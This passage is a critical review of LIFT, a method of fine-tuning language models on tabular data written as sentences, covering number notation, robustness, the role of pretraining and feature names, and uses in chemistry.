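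The LIFT paper attributes this to decimal notation. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 changes one character, while going from 0.99 to 1.00 changes three, so a small change in a feature can change the text a lot. These jumps occur at the same values of one feature regardless of the other, which would explain edges parallel to the axes. Decision trees also produce such edges, but LIFT did not behave especially like a tree. Across nine datasets, its predictions agreed most often with those of a support vector machine (86%), followed by a random forest (84.5%). Decimal notation does not explain every failure on tables, since rounding the numbers did not help in the 2026 tests of Claude, which used no fine-tuning.

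LIFT also had trouble with values missing from the training data. When Dinh and colleagues left out all samples with $x$ between −3 and 3, LIFT filled the gap well only for the linear function and did worse than the standard methods on the others. Outside the training range, it tended to repeat output values it had already seen. No method extrapolated well on all six functions, and nearest-neighbour methods and random forests cannot predict values outside the range they trained on. LIFT's loss may add to the difficulty, because it rewards high probability only for strings in the training data.

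### Outliers and altered inputs

A loss that doesn't depend on distance has an advantage when some training values are badly wrong. Under squared error, a point 100 units from the prediction counts 10,000 times as much as a point one unit away, whereas under cross-entropy the distance makes no direct difference. When Dinh and colleagues turned 2% of the training values into outliers, LIFT's error hardly changed, while the error of most standard methods rose sharply. With up to 20% outliers, GPT-3 did about as well as nearest-neighbour methods that use the median to resist outliers, but GPT-J did not.

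The same property explains why LIFT failed at ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights $w$ small by minimising

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

LIFT can't change the loss, but the user can change the data by adding one artificial row per feature, with $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in that feature's column, zeros elsewhere and a target of 0. Under squared error, this has the same effect as changing the loss, because the row for feature $i$ adds exactly $\lambda w_i^2$. Under cross-entropy, the row is just one more sentence, which the model can learn without changing its other predictions.

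That is roughly what happened. With one feature, GPT-J matched ordinary linear regression at every value of $\lambda$, and its error against the ridge solution grew from 0.016 at $\lambda=10$ to 170 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. The GPT-3 results appear to contain a mistake. GPT-3's error against ordinary regression is given as 0.915 in all 15 settings. At $\lambda=0$ the two kinds of regression are identical, so the two errors should be equal, but with one feature the error against ridge regression is 0.000.

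LIFT was much less robust to small changes in its inputs. On MNIST, Dinh and colleagues used an adversarial attack, which searches for the small change to an image that most increases a network's error. They had no access to GPT-3's weights, so they computed the changes for the small image network LeNet-5 and gave the altered images to LIFT. No pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIFT's accuracy fell from 98.15% to 44.88%, while LeNet-5 still scored 97.27%.

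Writing pixel values as text probably makes LIFT more sensitive to small changes. A background pixel that is nearly always `0` in training may become `2` or `3`, which is a tiny change in brightness but a different token. Random changes of 0.01 up or down in every pixel lowered LIFT's accuracy to 88.05% and left LeNet-5 unaffected. The attack did far more damage than these random changes, so the pattern of its changes must matter too.

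Training on noisy images gave partial protection. It raised GPT-J's accuracy under the same random changes from 55.83% to 94.12%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 96.88% to 93.78%. Dinh and colleagues did not test this training against the adversarial attack.

### Other ways of writing a number

To make the loss reflect distance, Dinh and colleagues proposed level encoding but did not test it. The user divides the range of the target into bins and gives each bin a binary code, chosen so that the number of differing bits grows with distance. For values from 0 to 3, the codes could be:

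- 00 for values from 0 up to 1
- 01 for values from 1 up to 2
- 11 for values from 2 to 3

The values 0.3 and 1.1 then differ in one bit, and 0.3 and 2.5 differ in two. Ordinary binary would use 10 for the last bin, which differs from the first bin in one bit and from the middle bin in two.

The idea has two problems. First, the codes are long, since 1,000 bins need 999 bits, while decimal notation needs three digits. Second, the loss would still not depend on distance. By the product rule above, the losses on the separate bits add up to $-\log p_\theta$ of the whole code, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct bin, so the loss is the same however the model spreads the remaining probability over near and distant bins. A better code could only make the right probabilities easier to learn.

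Song and Bahri tested a related code that uses the same number of bits as ordinary binary but is ordered to limit the damage from one wrong bit. It did not improve the predictions, and they suspect it is harder to learn. A simpler change that did help was training the model to write its answer several times and taking a majority vote on each digit, which reduced the large errors that come from one wrong leading digit.

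The order of the digits can greatly affect accuracy. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Papailiopoulos, Kangwook Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, starting from random weights and using the ordinary next-token loss. With sums written normally, as in 128+367=495, accuracy reached only slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When the researchers reversed the answer to 594, the model went from failing at addition to near-perfect accuracy somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

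Writing the last digit of the answer first helped because each step then needs only two digits and the carry. In the normal order, the first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers, since a carry can pass from the rightmost digits to the leftmost. Showing the intermediate steps helped further. With a detailed written calculation for each sum, 1,000 examples were enough, though each example was much longer. The models still struggled with numbers longer than those in training, so they had not learned a general procedure for addition.

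LIFT's linear test poses a similar problem on a larger scale, since the first digit of an average may depend on all 50 features. But reversing the digits is unlikely to help with regression. The last digits of a noisy measurement are close to random, so the model would have to start with the digits it can't predict. Normal order lets it predict the rough size first and then refine it. Lee and colleagues also found that reversed answers can lower the accuracy of a pretrained model, which has already learned numbers in their usual order. LIFT starts from a pretrained model, so any new notation would have to make up for that disadvantage.

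## What does the pretrained model contribute?

Pretraining could help LIFT in two ways. It may have given GPT-J and GPT-3 general skills, such as following a template and finding patterns in a sequence, that also work on strings of numbers. The models may also have learned facts about the subject of a table, for example that smokers tend to have higher medical bills. Dinh and colleagues tested for the general skills by replacing GPT-J with other models, and for the facts by changing the feature names.

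### Other models in place of GPT-J

One substitute had GPT-J's architecture but random weights, so it had no pretraining. Another was GPT-J after further training on gibberish. CodeGen and CodeParrot are language models trained mainly on computer code. The table gives each model's accuracy after LIFT, in percent.

| Dataset | Majority class | GPT-J | Random weights | GPT-J after gibberish | CodeGen | CodeParrot |
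|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 25.00 | 96.17 | 25.65 | 96.42 | 93.67 | 93.39 |
| Two circles | 50.00 | 75.92 | 49.88 | 68.67 | 53.02 | 50.08 |
| Iris | 33.33 | 96.67 | 27.78 | 94.44 | 43.31 | 60.00 |
| Customers | 68.18 | 85.23 | 52.47 | 67.43 | 45.96 | 43.11 |
| Wine | 38.89 | 93.52 | 22.22 | 84.26 | 77.78 | 33.88 |
| LED | 11.00 | 65.33 | 11.68 | 72.67 | 11.00 | 23.46 |

With random weights, the model's accuracy was never more than a percentage point above the majority-class baseline. Even that overstates its performance, because only 10 to 15% of its outputs were valid and Dinh and colleagues calculated accuracy on those alone. If invalid outputs counted as errors, as they do elsewhere in the paper, its accuracy on Blobs would be below 4%.

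LIFT failed without pretraining, but the test was hard. The model had to learn the template, the digits and the task from at most 2,000 sentences, with all 6 billion weights trainable and most training settings carried over from GPT-J. Transformers can learn from text starting from random weights. Lee and colleagues taught a much smaller one to add this way with a few thousand examples.

The gibberish results are harder to interpret. Accuracy hardly changed on Blobs and Iris, but on Customers it fell by 18 points, to just below the majority-class baseline. On LED it rose by seven points, higher than any method scored in the main comparison. The LED test set probably has about 100 rows, so the gain is about seven rows. Dinh and colleagues suggest that further training changes a large pretrained model only slightly. If so, the gibberish model kept most of what GPT-J learned from ordinary text,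 and its results can't show whether LIFT needs that text.

The code models did well on Blobs, and CodeGen did fairly well on Wine. On Customers, both scored more than 20 points below what always predicting the most common class would score, so the training itself may have gone wrong. Dinh and colleagues used the GPT-J settings for both models and did not report how many of the models' outputs were invalid.

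They conclude from these results that "pretraining on natural language data is necessary for LIFT". That is too strong, because the version of CodeGen they used has 2 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion, so the models differ in size as well as in the kind of data they were trained on. Both code models were also trained on some natural language, since programs contain comments and names in English. A proper test would compare two models of the same size, one trained on prose and the other on the same amount of code. The existing results support only the weaker conclusion that LIFT needs some kind of pretraining on small tables and that these two code models were poor replacements for GPT-J.

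### Do feature names help?

The TAE dataset contains ratings of teaching assistants. In the plain template, a row is a list such as x1=1, x2=23. With feature names, the same row describes a native English speaker who assists in a summer course with 19 students. Dinh and colleagues also tried shuffled names, which attach the values to the wrong features and produce phrases like "a 19 teaching assistant". If the model uses the meaning of the names, only the correct ones should help.

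They tested GPT-3 with two templates of each kind, except on Vehicle, where the two templates with correct names were identical. The figures are accuracies in percent, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | No names | Shuffled names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 70.2 ± 2.7; 72.0 ± 3.1 | 70.2 ± 5.3; 69.2 ± 2.7 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| TAE | 65.6 ± 6.6; 66.7 ± 5.5 | 60.2 ± 6.7; 64.5 ± 8.5 | 69.9 ± 9.3; 69.9 ± 6.7 |
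| German credit | 71.3 ± 5.2; 67.8 ± 2.7 | 73.0 ± 1.9; 71.7 ± 0.9 | 72.3 ± 1.7; 74.2 ± 1.3 |
| CMC | 57.7 ± 0.9; 57.4 ± 1.4 | 56.3 ± 2.1; 57.1 ± 4.2 | 57.4 ± 1.1; 56.3 ± 2.2 |

On Vehicle, as expected, correct names raised accuracy by three to five points, and shuffling them removed the gain. On TAE, the rise from 65.6% to 69.9% is smaller than the standard deviation. The accuracies are consistent with three runs on 31 test rows each, which would make the difference four predictions out of 93. On German credit, one template with shuffled names beat both templates without names, so something other than meaning must have affected the result. Names made no difference on CMC.

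Another comparison in the same paper weakens the Vehicle result. In it, the small Ada version of GPT-3 scored only 72.16% with names. The three larger versions did worse with names than without them, and the largest, Davinci, dropped from 71.47% to 68.16%. If names worked by helping the model recall knowledge, larger models should have gained more from them.

Names did not reliably help with regression either. With 40% of the insurance data, a descriptive sentence with the correct names cut the relative absolute error from 0.42 to 0.21, but the same kind of sentence with shuffled names cut it to 0.20. On student grades, names usually made no difference, though one template with correct names raised the error from 0.27 to 0.35 when all the data was used.

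### Names matter most when examples are few

These effects may be weak partly because LIFT had hundreds of training rows and could learn most of what the names convey from them. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of names changes with the number of examples. They gave five recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The 20 datasets came from nine scientific fields, and six of the datasets appeared after all five models' training data ended. They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean.

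Correct names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. Names alone were not enough, since the median with no examples was −0.335, worse than predicting the mean.

The names also had to fit the data. With five examples, Ma and colleagues found that rescaling the values so that they no longer suited the names cut the gain from 0.343 to 0.234. Shuffling the names cut it to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than using no names.

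They explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. If $f$ is a possible relation between the inputs and the target, then

$$p(f \mid \text{names}, \text{examples}) \propto p(f \mid \text{names}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, f).$$

The names enter the product only once, through the prior, which represents the model's assumptions before it has any data. Each example adds another factor, so the names have less influence as $n$ grows.

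To test this, Ma and colleagues built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had the same value in every example. Pressure, for instance, is force divided by area. If force and area are always equal in the examples, a model can tell which one divides the other only from their names. The models predicted the relation the names implied, and swapping the names reversed the prediction. When the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved gradually towards the examples. Four of the five models behaved roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, though that doesn't mean they carry out the calculation internally.

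These models are much stronger than GPT-3 and learned from the prompt, so the numbers don't apply to LIFT. The general point probably does, and it would explain why names helped LIFT so little on CMC, which has 1,473 rows.

### The same sensitivity as a source of error

A model that responds to useful names may also respond to meaningless changes. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) generated data from a linear function of ten features, then made changes irrelevant to the task, such as renaming "X0" to "First_Variable" or writing each row as JSON, a standard data format, instead of a sentence. The table shows how much the average error of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed on normally distributed data.

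| Change | Ten examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Feature names | 26.06% | 2.19% |
| Order of the features | 3.46% | 0.07% |
| Number of decimal places | 1.64% | 0.07% |
| Sentence or JSON | 5.70% | 23.78% |
| Order of the rows | 34.00% | 5.12% |

The study's best-known figure, a change of 82% from renaming the features, comes from a prompt with ten examples and differently distributed data. Fine-tuning, which is closer to LIFT, reduced the effect of renaming to 2%, less than the effect of training on the same rows in a different order. Format still had a large effect after fine-tuning, a change of 24%, but Liu and colleagues measured only the size of each change, so this could be an improvement. They fine-tuned only one model, on one kind of function.

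A language model's prediction can depend on every token in the prompt, including the column names. An accurate name can therefore make up for missing data, but a wrong name or a meaningless change of wording can add error. XGBoost, by contrast, makes the same predictions whatever the columns are called.

Even accurate feature names can introduce harmful bias. The German credit data record each applicant's sex and whether they are a foreigner. If the pretraining text links either one with being a bad borrower, the model may rate applicants lower because of it, even where the training rows show no such link. Dinh and colleagues warn of this bias but did not measure it. If names act as a prior, the bias should be strongest when there are few training rows, which is also when names improve accuracy most. Replacing the names with x1 and x2 would remove some of the cues, but it would not correct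 unfair decisions already recorded in the data.

Pretraining can also add details that aren't in the data. Dinh and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bank would accept one loan application from this dataset. Three of the five explanations mentioned a high income or salary, although the row includes neither.

### Model size and the number of examples

Larger models did not reliably make LIFT more accurate. Without feature names, Davinci was about one point ahead of Ada on Vehicle and one point behind on TAE. On the six regression functions with one feature, Davinci's error was slightly lower than Ada's on four and equal on two. Size helped more consistently when Dinh and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may teach a small model most of what a larger one would add on these tasks.

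They also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same number of examples. These are the results for GPT-3, in percent.

| Dataset | Examples | Majority class | In the prompt | Fine-tuned, same number | Fine-tuned, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 35 | 70.69 | 62.07 | 70.69 | 71.26 |
| TAE | 50 | 35.48 | 37.64 | 33.33 | 65.59 |
| Vehicle | 14 | 25.88 | 28.82 | 23.73 | 70.20 |
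| Hamster | 43 | 53.33 | 57.78 | 53.33 | 53.33 |
| Customers | 29 | 68.18 | 60.61 | 63.26 | 84.85 |
| LED | 33 | 11.00 | 8.00 | 11.33 | 69.33 |

(For LED, the paper's own version of this table has a majority-class baseline of 68.67%. That is logistic regression's accuracy in the main results, so it is probably a copying mistake. The 11.00% here comes from the main results.)

Dinh and colleagues call the two methods comparable when the number of examples is equal. They are, but mostly because neither learned much. Nearly every score is close to the majority-class baseline or below it. LIFT's advantage came from being able to use the whole dataset, but this did not help on Hamster, which has only 73 rows.

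Some later models learn far more from examples in a prompt. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.346 with five examples to 0.865 with 100, about level with the best standard methods. Liu and colleagues found no such improvement in GPT-4o-mini, which had an average error of 0.92 with ten examples in the prompt and 0.93 with 500. Fine-tuning on 4,000 rows reduced the error to 0.12, compared with 0.08 for linear regression.

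### Practice on made-up data

Some of LIFT's training may go into learning the form of the task, such as how many features to expect and which answers are allowed. Dinh and colleagues tried to teach GPT-J this beforehand. For each dataset, they generated clusters of random points with the same number of features and classes, fine-tuned GPT-J on them for two or three passes, and then switched to the real data. They left out GPT-3 because OpenAI's service didn't let them control the order of the training data.

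This warm-up raised accuracy when real training rows were scarce. The artificial data did not need to resemble the real data in any other way, which fits the idea that the model was learning the format. But the clusters could also have taught it that points with similar numbers tend to belong to the same class. Repeating the warm-up with random labels would separate the two explanations, because the format would stay the same but the clusters would no longer predict the labels.

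### LIFT in chemistry

Chemists often have only a few dozen measurements, so they would benefit from a method that gets more out of small datasets. Jablonka and three colleagues applied LIFT to chemistry in *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2024). They fine-tuned Ada on questions such as whether a given alloy forms a single phase, meaning one uniform structure. They used the same settings for every task and did not try to improve the prompts.

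*GPT-3 as a General-Purpose Chemistry Predictor*, an online summary of the paper, reports that with about 50 examples, Ada classified alloys about as accurately as a random forest trained on 1,126. For each task, the researchers also estimated how many times more data a rival method would need to match GPT-3 when data are scarce. A factor above 1 means GPT-3 would need less data.

| Task | Conventional method | Factor | Neural network | Factor |
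|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy phase | Random forest | 24 | CrabNet | 9.0 |
| Electronic energy gap | XGBoost | 4.3 | TabPFN | 0.62 |
| Solubility in fat | Gaussian process | 3.43 | TabPFN | 0.97 |
| Energy of dissolving | Gaussian process | 3.1 | TabPFN | 1.3 |
| Solubility in water | XGBoost | 1.0 | MolCLR | 0.002 |
| Carbon dioxide uptake | XGBoost | 0.40 | TabPFN | 12 |

The alloy result is by far GPT-3's best against conventional methods. For solubility in water, GPT-3 only matched XGBoost, and MolCLR needed about a five-hundredth as much data as GPT-3. With larger datasets, conventional models that use chemical features often caught up with GPT-3 or passed it.

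Memorised answers could explain some of the success. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* notes that Jablonka and colleagues also tested alloys for which a Google search found no exact match.

GPT-3 worked with several ways of writing a molecule, including systematic chemical names and SMILES, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds as a string of characters. Chemical names often gave the best results, which could mean that GPT-3 used chemistry it learned in pretraining. But names don't always do better. In *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether a molecule's melting point is high or low, and reached 69% accuracy with SMILES and 66% with names.

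Chemical knowledge could not have helped with one task in the same study, because the polymers were made of two imaginary building blocks. Each polymer was written as a string of 20 letters, A or B, and the model had to predict whether it would stick strongly to a surface. A fine-tuned Llama model, an open model from Meta, reached 96% accuracy, against 94% for XGBoost and 90% for a random forest. Llama must have learned the rule from the training strings, perhaps helped by general pattern-finding skills from pretraining. Its small lead over XGBoost suggests that those skills added little here.

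Van Herck and colleagues tested GPT-J and two newer open models on 22 datasets from working researchers. The fine-tuned models usually did better than random forests and XGBoost at simple two-way classification. For viscosity, 80 training examples were enough to reach 80% accuracy, about the same as the conventional methods. Kim, Jung and Schrier (2024) found in *Large Language Models for Inorganic Synthesis Predictions* that fine-tuned models were comparable to specialised ones, and sometimes better, at predicting whether chemists can make a compound.

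*Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules* reports accurate predictions on fairly coarse classification tasks, even when the researchers removed atoms or changed them at random. This robustness is useful if the data contain errors, but it could also mean that the model relied on broad patterns in the strings and made little use of individual atoms. That would be a weakness wherever a single atom changes how a molecule behaves.
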